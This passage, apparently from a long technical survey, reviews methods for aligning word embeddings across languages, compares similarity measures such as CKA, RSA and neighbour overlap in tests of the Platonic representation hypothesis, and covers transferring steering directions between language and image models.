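| Gujarati | 45.4% | 48.4% (Hindi) | 29.6% (French) |
| Hungarian | 53.2% | 56.3% (Finnish) | 36.7% (French) |

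Using a closely related language as a bridge added about four points on average, while a poor bridge lowered the score by around 20. A shortage of translated text didn't cause the drop for Nepali, since Estonian had slightly more sentence pairs than Hindi. But the map without a bridge had no dictionary, so the experiment doesn't show whether a bridge helps more than 500 word pairs would.

Alignment can pass through a chain of several bridge languages. In *Multilingual Word Embeddings for Low-Resource Languages*, Hangya, Severini and colleagues (2023) went from English through Spanish, Indonesian and Tagalog to Hiligaynon, a Philippine language for which they had only 345,000 words of text. At each step they trained the new language from scratch, using a seed dictionary that linked it to every language already in the chain. Words in the dictionary started at the vectors of their translations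 instead of at random positions. This beat mapping methods for seven of eight target languages, and it beat the same training without a chain for six. The advantage was clearest when a correct translation could appear anywhere in the top five or ten candidates, but accuracy was still far lower than for languages with more text. They also tried Zulu and Xhosa but got scores near zero, which they attribute to the lack of good dictionaries.

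### Changing the vectors instead of the map

The chain method already departs from ordinary alignment, because it trains the new language's vectors to fit those of another language. *Beyond Offline Mapping* (Ormazabal, Artetxe and colleagues, 2020) did this without a bridge. The team trained English vectors first and froze them. While training Finnish, they replaced skip-gram's neighbour vectors for the words in a starting dictionary with those of their English translations. The vector for the Finnish "koira" ("dog") was therefore trained to predict the English neighbour vectors for words like "tail" and "bark", which pulled it toward the vector for "dog".

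The starting dictionary could be as crude as a list of identically spelled words, because the program revised it during training. Across six languages in both directions, average P@1 rose from 65.1% for the best mapping method to 67.5%. The gain was larger from English to Finnish (45.1% to 51.5%) and from English to Chinese (33.4% to 38.8%). The method failed when the starting dictionary for Chinese contained only 244 shared numerals.

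Marchisio, Verma and colleagues (2022), in *IsoVec*, added a measure of isomorphism to the training objective itself:

$$\mathcal{L}=(1-\beta)\,\mathcal{L}_{SG}+\beta\,\mathcal{L}_{ISO}$$

The first term is the usual skip-gram loss, and the second penalises differences in shape from a fixed set of English vectors. The weight $\beta$ sets the trade-off between fitting the text and matching the English vectors. The best version with a dictionary started each dictionary word at the vector of its English translation. During training, it penalised the distance remaining between each pair after the best rotation.

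With 6,000 to 7,000 seed pairs, the method raised P@1 from 15.2% to 16.9% for Bengali and from 14.4% to 17.1% for Ukrainian. Tamil's rise from 11.6% to 11.8% is within the variation between runs. The method helped far more when the English vectors were trained on web pages with a different program, while the other languages' vectors were trained on news. In that setting, ordinary vectors aligned without a dictionary scored 0.0% for all three languages. A penalty that compared only sorted lists of cosines among the 2,000 most frequent words, with no information about which words corresponded, raised accuracy to 13.5% for Bengali, 13.1% for Ukrainian and 6.8% for Tamil.

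A better isomorphism score did not reliably bring better translation. When Marchisio and colleagues trained the Ukrainian vectors directly for relational similarity, that score doubled from 0.26 to 0.53, but P@1 was only 15.9%. The version that reached 17.1% had a relational similarity of 0.38. Across the Ukrainian runs, and separately across the Tamil runs, higher relational similarity went with lower accuracy (a correlation of −0.54 for each language). The mismatch was starker in Sannigrahi and Read's results. Training two languages together gave an average eigenvalue difference of 39.7 but a P@1 of only 28.4%, while separately trained vectors had a much worse difference of 156.8 and a P@1 of 54.8%. Once researchers train for similar geometry, finding it is weak evidence that the right concepts match.

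### Training both languages together

The most demanding remedy is to learn both languages at once from translated sentences. In *Analyzing the Limitations of Cross-lingual Word Embedding Mappings*, Ormazabal, Artetxe and colleagues (2019) used it to test whether the mismatch between languages comes from the languages themselves or from training their vectors separately. They took translated web text and matched the words in each sentence to those in its translation. In joint training, the model used each word to predict its own neighbours and those of its translation. For comparison, they trained separate vectors on the same text and mapped them. $\Delta$ is the eigenvalue measure, and lower values mean more similar spaces.

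| Translation into English from | P@1, mapped | P@1, trained together | $\Delta$, mapped | $\Delta$, trained together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish | 26.3% | 65.2% | 115.9 | 28.9 |
| Spanish | 65.4% | 68.7% | 47.8 | 31.2 |
| German | 65.3% | 70.6% | 39.4 | 32.8 |
| Italian | 64.1% | 71.5% | 43.9 | 26.5 |

With joint training, Finnish almost caught up with Spanish, although its collection had 55 million English words against 492 million for Spanish. So Finnish grammar doesn't prevent its words from sharing a space with English ones. But joint training used the word correspondences in the translated sentences, while the mapping method worked without a dictionary and ignored them. Part of the 39-point gain for Finnish may come from this extra information. The hub correction also narrowed the gap, to 68.3% for joint training against 34.8% for mapping.

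Joint training is much weaker without translated sentences. In *Cross-lingual Alignment vs Joint Training*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2019) found that whether joint training or mapping works better depends on the task, and proposed joint training followed by mapping. In the 2020 tests by Ormazabal and colleagues, this combination had only identically spelled words to connect the languages. It averaged 48.2%, compared with 65.1% for the best mapping method, and reached 3.6% from Chinese to English.

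### Languages inside one model

Developers train a multilingual language model on text in many languages, usually without marking which words correspond. Because the languages share one set of parameters, the model can save capacity by representing "lizard" and "lézard" in similar ways. *Concept Space Alignment in Multilingual LLMs* (Peng and Søgaard, 2024) measures how similarly ten models from four families represent corresponding words. The models date from 2022 to 2024, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest.

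They took 4,397 noun concepts from WordNet databases that share identification numbers across English, French, Romanian, Basque, Finnish, Japanese and Thai. For each word, they recorded one of the model's internal states, either directly or after asking the model to summarise the concept in one word. They fitted a Procrustes map to English on 3,000 concepts and tested it on the other 1,397.

With the summarising prompt, Llama2-13B (a 2023 model from Meta) matched 59.3% of French test concepts to English without a fitted map. About 15% of the French words are spelled the same in English, so spelling explains only part of this score. Fitting a map lowered it to 53.6%. On abstract concepts alone, the model with the map matched 63.5% for French but 2.2% for Thai. Two models built for many languages, the largest mT0 model and Aya 101, scored 34.4% and 32.7% on the same Thai test, so Thai itself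 was not the obstacle.

Abstract concepts aligned better than physical ones in every family. Peng and Søgaard consider word frequency the likely explanation, though they did not control for it. The abstract words had a median of 12,787 occurrences in English Wikipedia, against 5,122 for the physical words. The abstract words were also more ambiguous, with 2.9 senses on average against 2.0, which would be expected to make them align worse.

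They also conclude that all the languages are almost equally alignable with English. This rests on a ceiling, the score of a map fitted on all 4,397 pairs, including the test pairs. These are the results for Llama2-13B without the prompt:

| Language | No map | Map fitted on 3,000 other concepts | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 30.8% | 32.0% | 98.5% |
| Romanian | 21.1% | 14.6% | 96.1% |
| Basque | 13.7% | 5.7% | 97.0% |
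| Finnish | 9.5% | 3.9% | 93.7% |
| Japanese | 24.2% | 6.4% | 98.1% |
| Thai | 0.9% | 0.4% | 90.2% |

The vectors in this model have 5,120 dimensions, more than the number of pairs. A rotation in so many dimensions has about 13 million adjustable numbers. It can't match every pair exactly unless the Gram matrices agree, but a high P@1 only requires it to bring each word closer to its partner than to the other candidates.

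A shuffled control would show how much of the ceiling comes from this freedom. It would refit the map on English words paired with random Thai words, such as "lizard" with the word for "purchase". If the vectors were random and spread evenly over all 5,120 dimensions, the best rotation would still give each word a cosine of roughly 0.8 with its false partner and close to zero with everything else. P@1 would then be near 100% even though the dictionary was meaningless.

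Real vectors crowd into fewer directions, which gives a rotation less freedom to fit them, so the actual control would score lower. Having many dimensions doesn't guarantee a high ceiling. BLOOMZ-7B1's vectors have 4,096, but its ceilings were 34.5% for French and 11.1% for Thai. Peng and Søgaard report no shuffled control, so we can't tell from their figures how much of Llama's 90.2% for Thai reflects shared structure. In the 3.7-billion-parameter mT0 model, the ceiling was higher for Thai than for French (58.8% against 52.8%), but in the held-out test, which uses a map fitted on other concepts, Thai scored 4.7% and French 24.2%. A measure of shared structure should not rank the two languages in the opposite order from the held-out test. The two languages' ceilings weren't always similar. With the prompt, Llama2-13B's were 87.5% for French and 46.4% for Thai.

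The scores on new concepts, by contrast, are probably too low. With 3,000 pairs in 5,120 dimensions, the fit leaves many directions undetermined, and accuracy for French was still rising with more pairs, from 15.4% with 1,000 to 24.8% with 2,000 and 32.0% with 3,000. More pairs, or fewer dimensions, might reveal structure that this test missed.

*The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) and Jung and colleagues' 2026 study of Korean and English found related problems in other models. Neither repeats the test on 4,397 concepts, so they don't show whether the gap for Thai or Basque has closed in newer models.

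### Six predictions for concept maps

Applying this record to concepts inside AI models is an argument by analogy. It gives six predictions that experiments could contradict.

1. Accuracy falls as training data and objectives diverge. Two language models trained on similar text should align better than a language model and an image model, and a model and a person should align worse still. The evidence is stronger for data than for objectives, because a fitted rotation matched English vectors from five different training algorithms almost perfectly.

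2. A good average hides failures on rare and ambiguous concepts. When researchers sort their results by how often a concept occurred in training and how many senses its label has, accuracy should drop sharply at the difficult end, even for two similar models.

3. Matching without anchors fails first. As two systems become less alike, dictionary-free searches should start returning nonsense while maps fitted on a few hundred known pairs still work. This prediction has the most direct support, from the 2019 tests on 15 languages.

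4. Better anchors beat cleverer maps. A thousand more reliable pairs should usually help more than replacing a rotation with a flexible network. The number of pairs should matter even more than it did for 300-dimensional word vectors, because a language model's internal states can have thousands of dimensions. In such spaces, a good fit to the training pairs means little without a test on new concepts and a shuffled control.

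5. Joint training helps if it includes information about which items correspond. Sparse features learned on two models together, from the same inputs, should match more easily than features learned separately. The resulting agreement would be useful, but it would not show that the models had arrived at the same concepts independently.

6. A concept with no counterpart yields a confident false match. Nearest-neighbour retrieval will return a plausible human label for a model feature that no human word describes. Its similarity score should be somewhat lower than for true matches on average, but not by enough to settle individual cases.

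## What similarity scores between neural networks measure

Testing these predictions on neural networks requires a measure of how similar two networks are internally. The accuracy of a fitted map can serve as one, as P@1 did for languages, but many researchers skip the map and compute a representational similarity score. They give both networks the same inputs, such as 1,000 photographs, record each network's vector for each input, and calculate a single number from the two sets of vectors. The common scores measure different things, and researchers have drawn conflicting conclusions from them about the same networks.

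### Two scores that compare Gram matrices

Representational similarity analysis, or RSA, comes from neuroscience, where a brain region and a model have no coordinates in common. For each system, researchers make a table of how dissimilar each pair of inputs is, then compute the rank correlation between the two tables. The score is 1 if both systems rank all pairs of inputs in the same order of similarity. This score is nearly the same as the relational similarity that Vulić and colleagues computed for languages, except that they correlated the cosines instead of their ranks.

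Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed centred kernel alignment, or CKA, for comparing networks. Put one network's vectors side by side as the columns of $X$ and the other's, in the same order, as the columns of $Y$, and centre both sets. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\langle X^\top X,\;Y^\top Y\rangle}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert}=\frac{\lVert YX^\top\rVert^2}{\lVert XX^\top\rVert\,\lVert YY^\top\rVert}$$

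where the angle brackets mean multiplying corresponding entries and adding up the products. The first form is the cosine similarity between the two Gram matrices, each treated as one long list of numbers. The second gives the same result from $YX^\top$, the matrix whose singular value decomposition yields the best rotation. The fit of that rotation depends on the sum of the matrix's singular values, while the numerator of CKA is the sum of their squares. Because of the squaring, the directions along which the vectors vary most dominate CKA, as *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) explains.

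RSA and CKA compare the same pairwise relations that determine whether a rotation can fit. If a rotation fits exactly, the Gram matrices are identical and both scores are 1. A CKA of exactly 1 means that the two centred Gram matrices are proportional, so a rotation and a uniform change of scale would match every pair. An RSA score of 1 guarantees only that the distances are in the same order, and the distances themselves may differ.

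When either score is below 1, you can't tell from it where the mismatch is. CKA is 0.82 for the earlier example of four words in a plane, although three of the four words match perfectly. With 1,024 inputs there are 523,776 pairs, and each input is in only 0.2% of them. The score averages over the inputs the researchers chose, just as P@1 averages over the words in a test dictionary. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) finds that versions of CKA that emphasise close neighbours depend more on which images are used than versions that weigh all pairs.

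A few inputs can also dominate the average. In *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity*, Soares, Gawade and colleagues (2026) compared a set of vectors with a copy in which they had perturbed 2% of the vectors. As they made the perturbation stronger, CKA and their version of neighbour overlap both fell to nearly zero, even though the other 98% of the vectors were unchanged. Scaling every vector to length one limits this effect because it prevents any vector from being much longer than the others.

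### Neighbour overlap and the Platonic hypothesis

Neighbour overlap ignores most of the pairs. For each input $i$, it takes the set $N_X(i)$ of the $k$ nearest other inputs in one network and the set $N_Y(i)$ in the other, and averages the share they have in common over all $n$ inputs:

$$\frac1n\sum_i\frac{|N_X(i)\cap N_Y(i)|}{k}$$

If a photograph's ten nearest neighbours in one network include three of its ten nearest neighbours in the other, it contributes 0.3.

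The best-known use of this measure is in Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, which proposes that networks trained with different objectives, data and kinds of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models and found that the models that solved more image tasks were more alike. They then gave 1,024 images from Wikipedia to vision models and the images' captions to language models, and measured how much each item's ten nearest neighbours overlapped between the two kinds of model. The better a language model predicted text, the more its neighbours agreed with those of the vision models.

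The theoretical argument from Huh and colleagues resembles the account of how word vectors arise from co-occurrence counts. Suppose that every event produces both an image and a text, and that each preserves all the information about the event. Images and texts then have the same co-occurrence statistics. Certain networks that learn to tell which observations occur together will learn inner products that match a table of co-occurrences like the one behind skip-gram, so the image and text networks would end up with the same Gram matrix, apart from a constant. Real captions leave out most of what a photograph shows, and no photograph conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech", so Huh and colleagues expect convergence only up to the information that images and texts share.

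The evidence was much weaker than this idealised result. The highest overlap was 0.16, so an image and its caption shared on average 1.6 of their ten nearest neighbours, and Huh and colleagues left open whether that counts as strong alignment. They had also tried CKA and found only a very weak trend. They preferred neighbour overlap because they thought it might not matter whether two networks agree on how similar an orange is to Bill Gates. But it does matter for whether a rotation can map one network's space onto the other's, because that similarity is an entry in both Gram matrices.

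### How unrelated networks can score 0.8

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that a raw score means little unless we know what unrelated networks would score. With CKA, unrelated networks can score surprisingly high. Suppose that two networks each turn $n$ inputs into $d$-dimensional vectors of noise, where every coordinate is an independent random number with mean 0 and variance 1.

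The inner product of a vector with itself is about $d$, because it adds up $d$ squares that average 1. The inner product of two different vectors averages zero and has a typical size of $\sqrt d$. Each Gram matrix therefore has $n$ diagonal entries of about $d$ and roughly $n^2$ other entries of about $\pm\sqrt d$. When we multiply the two matrices entry by entry, the off-diagonal products have random signs and largely cancel, but the diagonal products are all positive and add up to $nd^2$. The squared length of each matrix is about $nd^2+n^2d$. Ignoring the small effect of centring,

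$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx\frac{nd^2}{nd^2+n^2d}=\frac{d}{n+d}$$

With 4,096 dimensions and 1,024 inputs, this gives $4096/5120=0.8$, even though the only similarity the two networks share is that each input is similar to itself. With 512 dimensions it gives 0.33, so a wider network looks more aligned even if it has learned nothing more. For two networks of widths $d_1$ and $d_2$ and $n$ inputs, the result is $\sqrt{\frac{d_1}{n+d_1}\cdot\frac{d_2}{n+d_2}}$. The effect is smaller for real vectors because they are concentrated in fewer directions than noise, but Gröger and colleagues found that it also occurs when two unrelated random networks process the same inputs.

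One remedy, specific to CKA, is to leave out the diagonal, as the usual unbiased version does. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) also recommends a corrected CKA for this reason. RSA doesn't have this problem with width, because it uses only pairs of different inputs and the correlation between unrelated tables averages zero.

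Neighbour overlap between unrelated networks is also expected to be low, whatever their number of dimensions. Each of an input's $k$ neighbours in one network has a $k/(n-1)$ chance of being among its $k$ neighbours in the other, where $n$ is the number of inputs. For ten neighbours and 1,024 inputs, the expected score is $10/1023$, or about 0.01. The score of 0.16 that Huh and colleagues reported is small in absolute terms but about sixteen times the chance level.

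The second source of inflation is the choice of layers. Nobody knows which layer of a vision model corresponds to which layer of a language model, so researchers usually compare all of them and report the highest score. A model with 24 layers and one with 32 give 768 comparisons, and the highest of 768 chance scores is above the average chance score. Gröger and colleagues prove that this inflation grows at most in proportion to $\sqrt{\log M}$ for $M$ comparisons. The inflation is tiny for neighbour overlap. If all inputs and layer pairs varied independently, the highest of the 768 chance scores would be about 0.013 instead of 0.010. But larger models tend to be wider and deeper, so for CKA the two sources of inflation add up and can look like convergence.

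### Shuffling the captions

The correction that Gröger and colleagues propose is a shuffled control, like the one missing from the study of multilingual models by Peng and Søgaard. They keep the image vectors in place and randomly reassign the captions, so that a photograph of a bridge might be paired with the caption of a portrait. They apply the same shuffle to every layer, compute all the scores again and take the highest. After several hundred shuffles, they know which scores can arise without any real correspondence. If $\tau$ is the score that only 5% of cases exceed and $s$ is the real score, the corrected score is

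$$s_{\mathrm{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

Suppose two small models have a raw CKA of 0.60 and a threshold of 0.50, while two large models have a raw CKA of 0.80 and a threshold of 0.75. The large models have the higher raw score, but the corrected score is 0.20 for both pairs.

Gröger and colleagues repeated Huh and colleagues' comparison, using 204 pairs of vision and language models. The table shows how strongly each score correlates with the language model's capability. The Procrustes row comes from a smaller set of models.

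| Score | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA, unbiased version | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes fit | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Overlap of 10 neighbours | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Overlap of 100 neighbours | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The trend in neighbour overlap remains almost unchanged, while the trends in the global scores become much smaller. Gröger and colleagues therefore replace the Platonic hypothesis with a narrower "Aristotelian" one, that networks converge on which items are near each other. Their result concerns how similarity grows with capability. Vision and language models still have some global similarity, since all 204 pairs scored above chance on both the global and the neighbour measures.

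The loss of the global trend is also disputed. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that correcting the highest score over all layers can remove a real trend, because the threshold rises with the number of directions a model's vectors actually use. For the first LLaMA models, the correction turned a trend of 0.68 into one of −0.85, and the researchers could predict this drop from each model's vectors without comparing any models. When they compared fixed layers instead, either the middle or the last, corrected CKA kept the direction of its trend. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

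### Which items are related, and how far apart

CKA covers all pairs of items and uses the sizes of their similarities, while neighbour overlap covers only close pairs and uses only the identity of the neighbours. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) argues that Gröger and colleagues attributed to the choice of pairs an effect of using similarity sizes. According to the paper, networks increasingly agree on which items are related, both locally and globally, but much less on how far apart the items are.

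To test this, they used a global measure that ignores distances, the minimum spanning tree. It can be built by going through the pairs of items from closest to farthest and linking two items whenever no chain of links already joins them, until everything is connected. For $n$ items, the tree always has $n-1$ links, and the score is the share of links that two networks' trees have in common.

Six items at positions 0, 1, 2, 8, 9 and 10 on a line form two groups of three. Each item's two nearest neighbours are the other members of its group, so neighbour lists with $k=2$ contain no information about how the groups relate. The tree includes the links 0–1, 1–2, 8–9 and 9–10, as well as 2–8, which connects the two groups.

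You et al. used the same 204 model pairs and the same shuffling correction. Every pair shared more tree links than chance would produce, and the overlap generally grew with model size. This tree-link overlap had a rank correlation of 0.968 with neighbour overlap, which they take as evidence that agreement extends from local to global scale.

The six items suggest that trees may overlap mainly because they share nearest neighbours. Four of the five links join an item to its nearest neighbour, and only 2–8 gives information about the arrangement as a whole. Shi and colleagues prove that a spanning tree contains every item's link to its nearest neighbour. In the vision and language models they examined, these links made up about 88% of those shared by two trees. There were more of the other shared links than expected by chance, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that their number grows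 with model size. Tree overlap is therefore weak evidence for global convergence, though this criticism doesn't affect the distinction between relations and distances.

For that distinction, You and colleagues kept the neighbours and tree links that two networks have in common but gave each a weight according to how well the distances agree. They first divided all distances in each network by a typical large distance, to remove differences of scale. If the rescaled distances for a pair are $a$ and $b$, its weight is

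$$w=\exp\left(-\frac{|\log a-\log b|}{\tau}\right)$$

Here $\tau$ is a tolerance, unrelated to the threshold in the shuffling correction. A smaller $\tau$ requires closer agreement. The table shows the weight of a pair whose distances differ by 10% and how much of the original corrected scores remained on average.

| Tolerance $\tau$ | Weight for a 10% difference | Neighbour overlap kept | Tree overlap kept |
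|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.00007 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

A strict tolerance penalises even small differences, so the steep fall is less dramatic than it looks. If the distances between shared neighbours differed by about 17% on average, with many small differences and a few large ones, neighbour overlap would fall to about 86%, 39% and 6%, almost exactly as observed. But distances in high-dimensional spaces tend to be similar, so 17% may still be large compared with how much distances vary among an item's neighbours.

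You and colleagues acknowledge that the scores had to fall, and rely more on how the trend with model size changed. Within families of language models, the rank correlation between size and neighbour overlap averaged 0.91 when they ignored distances, 0.74 at a tolerance of 1 and 0.38 at 0.1. Shrinking all the scores by the same factor would have left these correlations unchanged. At the strictest tolerances, very few pairs keep any weight, so some of the decline there may be noise. The drop at tolerances of 1 and 0.1 is better evidence that larger models agree more on which items are neighbours, but that their agreement on distances does not increase as much.

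Gröger and colleagues had also reported that networks agree on neighbours but not on local distances. They used a version of CKA that counts only extremely close pairs, and its raw scores were near 1 for almost any two models. This suggests that the score included so few pairs that it mostly reflected each input's similarity to itself. The graded test by You and colleagues is more convincing.

### The right region or a single rotation

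Matching neighbours are useful for a concept map even if the distances disagree. If "ocelot" is near "jaguar", "puma" and "leopard" in both models, a researcher who can match those three can find the right region for "ocelot". The size of that region depends on the number of items. Ten neighbours among 1,024 items are the closest 1%, but the closest 1% of a million items is 10,000. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) extended the original test from 1,024 captioned images to as many as a million, and found that the trend with language ability weakened as the collection grew. Overlap also falls sharply as the collection grows if $k$ stays at 10, though Shi and colleagues find it nearly stable if $k$ grows in proportion. Models may therefore agree on the closest 1% of items but not on the closest ten, and retrieval requires finding the single closest item.

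Similarity scores depend on the inputs as well as the models. In November 2026, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues tested newer models in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* On the Wikipedia captions, which are short and noisy, the best overlap between a vision model and the language model Qwen3-8B was 0.143. On two collections with cleaner, human-written captions, overlap between vision models and text-embedding models exceeded 0.3. Two models of the same kind reached about 0.5. These results fit the prediction that alignment gets worse as the data diverge, though images and text differ in more than their content.

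The relation between overlap and capability also depended on the captions. Across 21 language models, overlap with a vision model correlated with scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, at 0.66 for detailed captions and 0.46 for the Wikipedia captions. The correlation was still 0.59 after another model cut the detailed captions to a tenth of their length, so clean, relevant content seems to matter more than length. Overlap had no significant relation with scores on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics.

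Finding a region is a weaker result than finding a rotation. If the same six items lie in a plane and the second group is turned 90 degrees around its middle item, the distances within each group don't change, every item keeps the same two nearest neighbours, and neighbour overlap is 1. But no single rotation fits both groups, because the first needs none and the second needs a quarter turn. Tree overlap drops only to 0.8, because the bridge now runs from 2 to 9 instead of from 2 to 8. A researcher who fitted a map on the first group would misplace most of the second.

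A single rotation works only if distances agree between groups as well as within them. High neighbour overlap can justify looking for a concept near its known neighbours, or fitting separate maps for separate regions. It doesn't justify using one map for the whole space to transfer an arbitrary direction, such as the one from "dog" to "elephant". Such a transfer has worked between two models, which is more direct evidence than any of these scores that some distances do agree.

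Herbst and colleagues compressed each layer's vectors to the directions with the most variance and found that about 100 dimensions were enough to preserve most of the neighbour overlap between vision and language, although the language models' vectors have 1,536 to 5,120 dimensions. A rotation in 100 dimensions has only 4,950 adjustable numbers, so determining it might take far fewer anchor pairs than in the full space. But neighbour overlap alone doesn't show that a rotation would fit well in those 100 dimensions.

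### One misplaced concept among a hundred

Individual concepts can be badly wrong even when the similarity score is nearly perfect. Suppose two models represent 100 concepts in ten groups of ten, including ten wild cats and ten patterned fabrics. Concepts have a cosine of 0.8 within a group and zero across groups. The models agree on everything except "ocelot". The word was rare in the second model's training data and appeared mostly in descriptions of clothes with an ocelot print, so that model places "ocelot" among the fabrics.

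The models differ on 19 of the 4,950 pairs of concepts: nine pairs of "ocelot" with another cat, and ten of "ocelot" with a fabric. RSA and CKA are both 0.98, and the overlap of nine neighbours is about 0.97. The shuffling correction would change little, because the average agreement is far above chance.

A Procrustes map fitted on the other 99 concepts matches all of them exactly. It maps the first model's "ocelot" to the second model's wild cats, so retrieval returns the name of another cat. The second model's own "ocelot" is among the fabrics. A researcher who tried to steer the second model with the mapped direction would activate something related to cats, and might well mistake that for success.

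Scoring each concept separately would reveal the problem, because none of the nine neighbours of "ocelot" in one model are among its neighbours in the other. Thompson and colleagues scored words separately when they compared "beautiful" with "beau". *Investigating the Effects of Fairness Interventions Using Pointwise Representational Similarity* (2023) does the same for single inputs to neural networks, and finds that two networks are more likely to disagree about inputs unlike their training data.

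## Carrying concept directions from one model to another

Similarity scores summarise how two models arrange their inputs. A more direct test is to move a concept direction from one model into another and see whether it works there. Researchers first find or label the concept in a source model. They then run the same texts or images through both models, or look up the same words in both, and fit a map on these anchor pairs. They use the map to move the direction into the second model, the receiver, and use it there for steering or as a probe, which scores how strongly a text expresses the concept.

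Carrying concept directions between models can save a lot of work, because finding and labelling concepts is slow and some models are easier to study than others. *Translating between Latent Spaces*, from a 2022 research programme, proposed starting with simple concepts in simple models. In a test on two small image networks, the team encoded a picture of a shoe and the same picture with two white pixels added on top, and took the difference between the encodings as a direction for shoe height. Moving along this direction made shoes taller in the smaller network. In the larger network, the direction found in the same way also made them brighter, and the team tried and failed to separate the two effects.

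Transfer between language models of one family is an easier test than transfer between families, because models of one family share much of their training text. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) describes using a fitted linear map to carry steering directions from a small model into a larger one. In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025), researchers fitted such a map on the models' output vectors for words and carried directions from Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters into one with 8 billion. Most of the carried directions had effects similar to the originals.

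### A direction for every word

Murphy and Brostow ran that test on a large scale, using a direction for each of several thousand words. They obtained the directions with the Jacobian lens, a tool from Anthropic's paper on verbalizable representations. A language model scores a possible next word $t$ by the inner product of its final internal state with the word's output vector $u_t$, apart from a normalisation. If someone adds a small vector $\delta$ to the state at an earlier layer $\ell$, the final state changes by about $J\delta$. Here $J$ is the Jacobian, a table of how much each number in the final state changes for a small change in each number of the earlier one. It varies from text to text, so the lens averages it over many passages:

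$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{p'\ge p}\frac{\partial h_{L,p'}}{\partial h_{\ell,p}}\Big],\qquad v_t=J_\ell^\top u_t$$

In this formula, $h_{\ell,p}$ is the state at layer $\ell$ and position $p$, $h_{L,p'}$ is the final state at position $p'$, and the sum covers $p$ and all later positions. Adding $\delta$ to the state at layer $\ell$ changes the word's score by about $u_t\cdot J_\ell\delta=v_t\cdot\delta$. For a $\delta$ of fixed length, the increase is largest when $\delta$ points along $v_t$. The lens vector $v_t$ is therefore the direction that, on average, most raises the model's tendency to produce the word at that position or later.

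Murphy and Brostow first tested the vectors in the models they came from. In 18 of 19 models, adding a word's vector at a middle layer made that word the top prediction for at least 92% of the words they tried. Steering toward "dog" should also raise "puppy" as a side effect, in proportion to $v_{\text{puppy}}\cdot v_{\text{dog}}$, which is an entry in the Gram matrix of the lens vectors. If two models have the same Gram matrix, a rotation maps each vector in one model to its counterpart in the other and preserves these side effects.

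### Three hundred new words in 56 pairs of models

The main experiment used 17 language models from five families, in 56 directed pairs, each joining models from different families. For each pair, Murphy and Brostow fitted a Procrustes rotation on 6,000 words and tested it on 300 others that shared no word stem with them. They steered the receiving model once with the rotated vector and once with its own vector for the same word, and recorded how each changed the scores of 2,499 other words. The table gives the rank correlation between the two sets of changes. The best linear map comes from ridge regression, which fits an unrestricted matrix but penalises large entries.

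| Map | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Rotation after evening out each model's variance | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Best linear map | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Rotation fitted on shuffled word pairs | 0 or below | 0 or below |

The rotation kept 92% of what the best linear map transferred. Most of the remaining difference disappears once each model's vectors are rescaled using only that model's own variance, so the two spaces differ partly in scale along each direction. The rotation transferred the effect on the target word more reliably than the side effects. In late layers, the rotated vector ranked the intended word first among 2,500 candidates at least about 97% of the time in every size group.

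Transfer between language models also works without the lens. When Murphy and Brostow used ordinary internal states, averaged over snippets ending in each word, the rotation reached 0.81 and the linear map 0.89. A rotation fitted on the states for words also carried directions for seven character traits between four models trained to follow instructions, though with a substantial loss. Over 12 pairs of models, the transferred directions had on average 57% of the effect of the receiving model's own directions, with a 95% interval from 38% to 78%.

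### From text to images

Murphy and Brostow also rotated vectors from language models into three kinds of image model. The "elephant" example came from Qwen3-VL, which answers questions about pictures. They repeated the test with 24 pairs of objects and counted how often the model named the new object. With the image generator SDXL, they counted how often the picture showed the new object instead of the one in the prompt. Their third test used 19 image classifiers trained to sort photographs into 1,000 numbered categories, none of which had ever processed text. The lens gives each category a direction, as it does for a word.

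| Transfer | Receiver's own vector | Best linear map | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model to Qwen3-VL | 99% | 84% | 87% |
| Language model to SDXL | 89% | 66% | 55% |
| Language model to classifier (gain in log-odds) | 13.5 | 3.68 | 3.10 |
| Classifier to language model (gain in log-odds) | 15.7 | 3.66 | 3.11 |

Qwen3-VL and SDXL were both trained on images paired with text, which may have brought their geometry closer to that of language. Even a rotation fitted on GloVe vectors, which are built from word co-occurrence counts alone, succeeded in 51% of the Qwen3-VL tests and 43% of the SDXL tests.

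The classifiers are the cleaner test of whether images and text lead to the same structure. Concept vectors transferred both ways in all 437 pairs of a classifier and a language model, but weakly. The rotated vectors had 23% of the effect of the receiving model's own vectors in one direction and 20% in the other. These percentages compare changes in log-odds, so the gap in the odds themselves is much larger. A gain of 3.10 in log-odds multiplies the odds of the target category by about 22, while the classifier's own vector multiplies them by more than 700,000.

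About two thirds of the gain also went to the target's siblings in WordNet. For example, a rotated direction for one breed of dog might mostly push the classifier toward dogs in general. The target-specific part of the effect put the target ahead of all its siblings in 47% of tests, compared with 29% expected by chance.

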